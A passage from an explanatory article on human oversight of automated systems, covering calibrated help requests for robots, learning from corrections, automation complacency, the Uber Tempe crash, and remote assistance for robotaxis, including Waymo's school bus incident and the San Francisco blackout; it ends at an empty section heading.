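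*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for correcting such probabilities with the help of known cases. The best-known use in robotics is KnowNo, a 2023 system from Princeton and Google DeepMind in which a language model picks a robot's next step from a list of options. The method works like this:

1. The developers collect test scenes and record the right option for each.
2. For every scene, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
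3. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off. With 99 scenes and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose own score is no higher than the cut-off.
5. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With a cut-off of 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. For a plate, the model gives "sink" a probability of 0.95, so the robot goes ahead. For the pill bottle, it gives "leave it" 0.48, "cupboard" 0.41 and "bin" 0.08. Two options remain, so the robot asks for help.

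If new scenes resemble the test scenes, the remaining options will include the right one at least 90% of the time. This is an average over all scenes, so a robot that is always right about plates could meet the target even if it is wrong about most medicine bottles.

A robot that asks for help when its estimated uncertainty is high won't ask when it is confidently wrong. If the model mistakes the label for blank and gives "bin" a confidence of 0.97, only that option remains, and the robot throws the medicine away. If a robot is confidently wrong in 1% of jobs, even a helper who never makes mistakes can't get the failure rate below 1%. Calibration can compensate for overconfidence that appears in the test scenes, but only by loosening the cut-off until the robot asks about nearly everything. Developers can prevent some of these errors with a fixed rule based on the possible harm rather than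 the model's confidence, such as always asking about medicine.

KnowNo also assumed that the robot could carry out whichever option the person chose. Yuan and colleagues drop this assumption. Their system samples several movements, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then chooses among them or answers "none of the above". If several outcomes remain after calibration, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none" remains, it asks her to correct the movement. Separating the two cases saves her effort, because she can answer a question in a moment but needs equipment and skill to demonstrate a movement. They report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that didn't calibrate the model.

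Users care more about whether the whole job succeeds than whether a single choice is right. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore set the threshold for asking by running complete tasks. They train a small network to predict how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's. Then they try many thresholds and keep those with so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation. If the target is at most 10% failures, a single threshold tested on 100 runs could have no more than four failures at the usual 5% level of significance. If they tried ten thresholds, the limit for each would drop to two, because at least one of ten is more likely to pass by luck.

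In simulated tasks with three different models, this raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that never asked, and it met the chosen target in most settings. Some of that gain came from the expert, who supplied the movement whenever the robot asked. The small network learns from actual mistakes, including ones that the researchers provoked by showing the robot misleading examples, so it can catch some errors that the main model makes with high confidence. It has no such basis for spotting a kind of mistake that never occurred in its training.

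*INSIGHT* (2025) tracks how uncertain a vision-language-action model is about each small piece of its output, and trains a second network to recognise from patterns in that uncertainty over time when the robot needs help. Training on detailed labels of when the robot needed help gave the most reliable results. Conformal prediction was useful for comparison, but the paper concludes that robots acting over many steps need methods designed for that setting.

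### Learning from corrections

An answer can also help with later cases, because the developers can train the robot on it. This makes asking more worthwhile than it seems from the rule, as long as similar cases come up again.

The standard method for teaching a robot through an expert's corrections is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. A robot trained only to imitate an expert's demonstrations sees few mistakes, so when it drifts slightly off course, it meets situations the expert never showed it and makes bigger mistakes. In the worst case, doubling the length of a job quadruples the expected number of errors. In DAgger, the robot acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add her answers to the data and retrain the robot. After several rounds, the expected number of errors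 grows only in proportion to the length of the job.

People find it awkward to say what they would have done with an arm they aren't controlling. In HG-DAgger (2019), the human-gated version, a person watches the robot and takes over when she sees trouble, and the robot learns from what she does while in control. This requires someone to watch the whole time. Robot-gated versions let the software decide when to call her, but it may not call her when it is confident and wrong.

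Fleet-DAgger (2022) extends the idea to many robots and a few people. The software ranks the robots by how much they need help, sends the available people to those at the top, and trains a shared model on all the corrections. Its developers tried it with 100 simulated robots, and with four real arms and two remote helpers. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of connected robots, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) warn that when robots share what they learn, a skill learned on one body may not transfer to another, and unsafe knowledge can spread through a whole fleet.

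Developers also try to avoid retraining the whole model after each correction. Yuan and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train a small addition that adjusts the robot's movements, so that new lessons don't erase old abilities. Liu and colleagues avoid retraining entirely by storing the expert's corrections in a memory that the robot consults when it encounters a similar scene.

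A robot that learns only by imitation tends to stay near its teacher's level. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learns from whether its attempts succeed, can take it beyond that level. In HIL-SERL (2024), from the University of California, Berkeley, people stepped in while robots practised precise jobs such as inserting parts into a computer. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each task, the robots succeeded almost every time. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that, by its own figures, training on corrections and on the robot's own attempts had more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso.

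In HIL-SERL, people intervened less and less as training went on and hardly at all by the end, which is fairly direct evidence that the need for help can fall. But each robot was practising one task in one place. A home robot has to work in new kitchens, and its owner gives it harder chores once it has mastered the easy ones, so requests for help could stay level or rise even as the robot improves. The order-packing business that uses Physical Intelligence's models reports less fatigue among its remote helpers but does not give a rate of requests.

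A robot may ask for help less often because it has improved or because it has become overconfident. For example, suppose a robot asks about 10 jobs in 100 and gets 1% of the others wrong. After an update, it asks about only 4 and gets 2% of the others wrong. Requests have fallen by 60%, but the mistakes it makes without asking have roughly doubled, from 0.9 to 1.9 per 100 jobs. To detect this, a company has to check a sample of the jobs on which the robot didn't ask.

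A company whose robots ask people for help has to keep measuring how often those people make mistakes. As a robot learns to handle the common cases, more of its questions are about unusual ones, and people's error rate on those may be much higher than it was when the company first worked out that asking was worthwhile.

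## How well people supervise automated machines

When a robot asks for help, the person helping knows when to look, but a supervisor has to notice without a prompt that something is going wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard. She was writing about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, but engineers still cite the paper when discussing cars and robots.

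Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. She also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She then needs more skill than usual because something unusual is happening, but she has had less practice since the machine took over the routine work. If the computer makes better decisions than she does, it is also unclear how she could tell when one is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

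Written procedures don't solve this, because they can't cover every failure and the operator has to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to training and design in general, which usually treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove but would rarely succeed if people didn't adapt.

### Awareness, vigilance, complacency and skill

Supervisors fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

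*Loss of situation awareness* means that the supervisor no longer knows what is going on, what it means or what will probably happen next. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time. Even if she is alert and skilled, she may not know that the robot arm in front of her has picked up a bottle with a loose cap.

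*Falling vigilance* is a decline in attention during a long watch in which little happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that jumped round a dial once a second, and report the rare double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge cites his work to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for longer than about half an hour. His figures don't support a claim that strong, but missing one signal in four is serious when the signal is a child in the road. Shorter watches and alarms help.

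*Automation complacency* means that someone who has come to rely on a machine checks it too little. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software watched the engines. People caught about 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines did well, so boredom can't explain the result. Those with several tasks were spending their attention where they thought it was needed, which a rest break wouldn't change.

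*Loss of skill* takes months or years. According to Bainbridge, operators lose precise timing first, so a former expert overcorrects like a beginner and then can't tell whether a problem comes from the process or from her own control of it. Thinking skills may decline more than manual ones. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still fly by hand mostly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were without the computer.

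Newer evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics whose doctors had begun using software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced, but in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may also have contributed. These doctors had learned to do the job without the software, whereas many future supervisors of robots won't have learned to do the robots' work themselves.

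### More automation, worse recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, usually with students as operators. At a higher degree, the software did more at the same stage of the work or also handled later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action.

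They measured the relation with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If performance improves with every increase in automation, tau is +1. If it gets worse every time, tau is −1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
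| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help when the machine worked normally and hurt when it failed. Tau gives only the direction and consistency of an effect, so these figures don't show how much worse people became. The results for workload and awareness are also statistically borderline. One of the 18 experiments, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, is especially relevant because its participants controlled a simulated robot arm. It showed the largest reduction in workload and the most consistent loss of awareness.

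The harm seemed greatest when software went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure probably comes from only two of the six, since the others don't seem to have measured recovery. Similarly, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they released the weapon than when the computer did everything.

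Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these student experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Professional training may protect operators from it, or so many other things may affect performance in a real control room that the effect of one change in automation is hard to detect. Either way, the student experiments tell us more about how a novice would supervise a home robot than about how a nuclear crew would supervise a plant.

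### How long it takes to take over

Cars provide the most data on handovers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took control an average of about 2.7 seconds after a warning was given or a hazard appeared. In that time, a car at 45 mph travels 54 metres. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road. Times vary much more without time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 people in a simulator to take over when they felt ready, and they took between 2 and 26 seconds.

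A person who has just taken over from an automated machine may not yet be able to control it steadily or understand what is happening around it. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding separately, in a task resembling a remote supervisor's job. They showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on an overhead plan. People's judgement of the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

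Those studies cover drivers who can look away until the car alerts them. Results are less consistent for partial automation, where the driver must watch constantly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

Recent robot experiments suggest that giving the supervisor something to do helps. Chen and colleagues' operators took part in drilling every hole, so they never had to take over without having been involved. This may be one reason they coped better than the fixed program when much of the target was out of sight. Operators who are regularly involved can still miss problems, as Pagliara and colleagues' operator did when the arm collided with itself.

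### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death of a pedestrian involving an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

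| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then unknown and vehicle by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
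| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the lane; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

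Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. To avoid braking violently for hazards that weren't there, the software waited one second while it checked again or the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when that second began. After that, it would brake hard only if braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond.

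While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. But her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

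The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains this better than falling vigilance does, because she started streaming before the car reached a public road. She had already completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Although her streaming could also be called simple rule-breaking, an employer should plan for a habit this common. Uber rarely checked the videos of its operators, yet it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

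The company had also removed other protections:

- Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each car and logged events. Uber gave both jobs to one person after installing a tablet that made logging easier, which let it run more cars.
- The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the system avoided a dummy or slowed the car substantially.
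- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in the field.

The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's braking on. It had also dropped the one-second wait and limited its tests to 25 mph.

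Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, which settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer argued a death was inevitable with only one person in the car, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Scholars often cite her as a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

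### Oversight as an excuse

Uber could justify withholding automatic braking because a person was there to brake. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, describes a similar danger in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee official algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In his view, the evidence shows that people can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart.

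Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it still makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and moves the blame for its errors to the person overseeing it. He therefore wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

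Others reply that badly designed oversight is a poor argument against oversight in general. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and the right intentions. Green could accept most of this. The two sides disagree about whether organisations can create those conditions for someone who mostly watches, and whether they will pay to do so.

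Airlines have tried hardest to make supervision work. Pilots supervise an autopilot for most of a flight, with one assigned to fly and the other to monitor and call out deviations. Both return to a simulator regularly, often every six months, to rehearse failures such as the loss of an engine. American rules limit how long a two-pilot crew may fly, and since 1981 have banned non-essential tasks and conversation at low altitude. Fatal airline accidents are now extremely rare. This is partly due to better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control, so the record can't prove that supervision works. But it shows that people can supervise automation for decades without the frequent disasters one would expect from a simple reading of Bainbridge.

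In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 at cruising altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained for unreliable speed readings at that height. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew didn't recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. In 2018 a faulty sensor caused software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manuals. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and switched off the motor that was moving the tail. The next crew didn't switch it off, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

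Aviation therefore supports the reply to Green for failures that crews have rehearsed and understand, but much less for other failures. It is also expensive, because each machine needs two trained professionals. One person serving many vehicles, or a remote helper for home robots, can give each machine only a small fraction of that attention.

### When a supervisor adds safety

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs. Bainbridge therefore concludes that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A machine can also give its supervisor more time by stopping safely before it calls for help.

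A supervisor needs *enough information*, including how the machine interprets its surroundings and what it is about to do. Vasquez had no display showing that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead. A person who is asked a direct question can still answer wrongly. In 2026, a driverless car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant misread the scene. Bainbridge adds that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control.

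*Real authority* means she can stop the machine without asking permission, and without losing pay or falling behind a quota if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Vasquez could take control just by braking or steering, but her case shows that authority is of little use without the other conditions.

Operators need practice to retain their skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. At one plant she knew of, operators arranged their own practice by switching the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present.

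Finally, the supervisor's *errors have to differ from the machine's*. Suppose software misses one hazard in 1,000 and a person misses one in 10. If their errors are unrelated, one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. But if the software mostly misses people in dark clothes at night, and the supervisor is watching the same dim camera picture, she might miss six in 10 of the hazards the software misses, and six in 10,000 would get past both.

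Her own mistakes count as well. She makes the work safer only if

machine's error rate × share she catches × harm of an error > rate of wrong interventions × harm of one.

If a robot makes a harmful mistake in 10 of 10,000 jobs, a supervisor who catches half of them prevents five. If she also intervenes wrongly in one job in 1,000, she causes about 10 new problems. The work would be safer without her if those problems are as serious as the robot's mistakes, but she is still well worth having if a wrong intervention only makes the robot pause for a minute. As the robot improves, she has fewer mistakes to catch, so her wrong interventions have to become rarer or less harmful too.

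## Remote assistance for fleets of driverless cars

Most companies that run driverless taxis use remote assistance instead of having someone watch each car, so one person can serve dozens of cars. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies to ask how this works. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likened the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its own agents don't follow a car.

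### From question to answer

A Waymo car sends a request for help when the scene is ambiguous, and sometimes as a second check when the software could already proceed with confidence. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The easiest questions are whether the cabin is clean or still occupied. For harder ones, the agent provides a path around an obstacle.

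The information an agent receives depends on the company. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned actions. Motional's staff get feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but no picture or sound from the cabin.

Motional's reply describes the exchange in the most detail, using the example of a crowded pick-up area with unusual traffic controls:

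1. The car recognises that the situation is unusual and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends the agent the scene and a plan of its own.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment, and carries it out only if it judges the manoeuvre safe.
5. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone.

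Waymo says agents answer a car's questions within seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before the answer arrives. In a video Waymo cites, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, so the car waited. By Shi and colleagues' test, this is assistance rather than driving, because the agent's input goes into the car's planning.

Motional also uses the answers to train its software. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. After Motional improved the cars' lane changing, that share fell to about 6%. The mix of problems can therefore change a lot as the software improves, though these shares don't show whether the cars need help less often.

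### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's remote staff normally give advice or send simple commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. Tesla says in its reply that they may also drive the car directly once they have tried everything else. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a car stuck in a bad place move without waiting for a field worker or a police officer.

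If a remote operator's video is 0.3 seconds old, a car moving at 10 mph is 1.3 metres further along than it appears. That is tolerable when the car is backing away from a barrier, but not when somebody is standing by the bumper. Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its video delay is.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, if a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. It comes close to remote driving, and whether it counts as such depends on how much the software still decides about the car's movement.

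Direct control is most useful when the software rejects every path a person suggests, since a car that accepts only advice then has to wait for someone to reach it. But an intruder could use the same channel. Aurora points out that its trucks don't accept remote steering or braking from anyone, so neither its staff nor a hacker can drive one remotely.

### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, reports that none of the seven companies would say how often people intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests would be misleading because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo treated that figure as a trade secret.

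Even that proportion would be hard to interpret. Waymo noted in a filing with California's regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain the car needed the help it got. Still, a company could publish how many answers its cars acted on and how many of those were wrong.

The companies were more forthcoming about latency. All of these figures are one-way:

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
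|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office compares these figures with the finding by Neumeier and colleagues that a delay of 300 milliseconds makes remote driving worse. The comparison is weak because the Neumeier figure was for a round trip and the study's participants were steering. A round trip between an American street and an agent in the Philippines would take about half a second, which would be bad for driving. But an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference to an agent who needs several seconds to read and answer a question. The time from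 question to answer matters more, and Waymo describes that only as "a matter of seconds".

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, which Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Agents abroad need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve, and leaves collisions and other complex cases to a team in the United States. Markey's office considers a foreign licence a poor substitute for an American one, since road rules differ between countries.

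Working conditions also vary and probably matter at least as much as distance. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. It also turns badly handled sessions into practice simulations, which give agents some of the feedback the job otherwise lacks. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could reward haste, but Waymo also withdraws agents' certificates after a mistake until they retrain.

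### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next.

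Three ordinary vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the car followed, and nobody was hurt.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. The assurance is credible when the car's sensors can reveal the mistake, for example when an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it. In Austin the car asked because its own evidence was inconclusive, so it couldn't tell that the answer, "No", was wrong. A collision check wouldn't have helped either, because the lane ahead was probably clear.

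Waymo could still program its cars to treat such answers more cautiously. Without the agent's answer, this car would have stayed stopped at least a little longer. A car could stay stopped behind anything it detects as a possible school bus unless a second agent agrees that it can pass. Waiting would waste a minute if there were no school bus, but passing a real one could kill a child.

Markey's office also wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan, where the usual delay is 150 milliseconds, and the arms were still out when the car moved off. The agent more probably misread the scene, though the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't yet give a probable cause. One case can't show how often agents are wrong.

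Waymo had already tried to fix how its cars behaved around school buses. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, which it said it had finished installing the month before. Most of the known incidents came afterwards, including the one on East Oltorf Street. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The fault that the recall was meant to correct could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping, which fits the January case. But it isn't publicly known how many of the other cars had received a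 wrong answer from an agent.

### How many cars one person can serve

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a way of estimating it in the early 2000s. It uses the *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the *interaction time*, which is how long a person needs to deal with it:

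fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can serve ten robots, because the first needs help again just as she finishes with the tenth.

Waymo's figures of 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, allow a similar rough calculation. If an agent needs 30 seconds for each request, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, or one from each car about every 21 minutes. If the cars send requests more often than that, a queue forms and grows until the waiting cars slow the flow of new requests.

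The 30 seconds is an assumption. Some of the 70 agents also deal with collisions and towing, and some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging, so the real limit could be higher or lower.

Waymo's fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The article also cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. With 70 agents, each of those 20,000 cars could get an answer only once every two hours and 23 minutes. Answering each car every 21 minutes would take about 470 agents. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than before, so the staff needn't grow as fast as the fleet. It hasn't published the rate, and in March 2026 it declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

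A shared pool of agents works well as long as cars run into trouble independently. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of between one and two seconds if 70 agents are busy 90% of the time and requests arrive at random. This estimate does not hold when something confuses hundreds of cars at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police had to direct traffic.

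Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited on streets that were already jammed.

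The city later obtained some numbers. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of them the car eventually drove on, which leaves about 64 that people had to clear by hand. (A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that was the number of stoppages.)

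The earlier calculation shows how such waits can arise. Suppose all 70 agents served only these 829 cars, and each car could drive for three minutes between questions. At 140 answers a minute, each car would get an answer every 5.9 minutes at best. It would drive for three of those minutes, spend half a minute with an agent, and wait for nearly two and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, the same 70 agents could serve the whole fleet without noticeable delay.

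Most of the 1,593 stoppages probably did little harm, but a few held up emergency crews:

- A Waymo car was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation, and they had to move it before other engines could get in.
- Another car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services was still on hold ten minutes after the first call.

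Emergency dispatchers rang that hotline 31 times in about five hours and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Calls to the hotline and requests from the cars therefore backed up at the same time and for the same reason.

Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At first it kept the number of stoppages confidential. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city has records of at least four such incidents. The city says its own count is surely too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

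Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three hours after firefighters went to the substation, and most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he observes that some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Somebody who handles requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for help. Smith also asks whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help has reached a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses where a human driver wouldn't arguably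 belongs in a lower class of automation, one that depends on a person to take over.

He also considered a simpler explanation, that the cars had lost contact with the agents. The power cut knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo described a backlog, which suggests that many requests got through. In an earthquake they might not, and extra agents would not help then.

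### What Waymo changed

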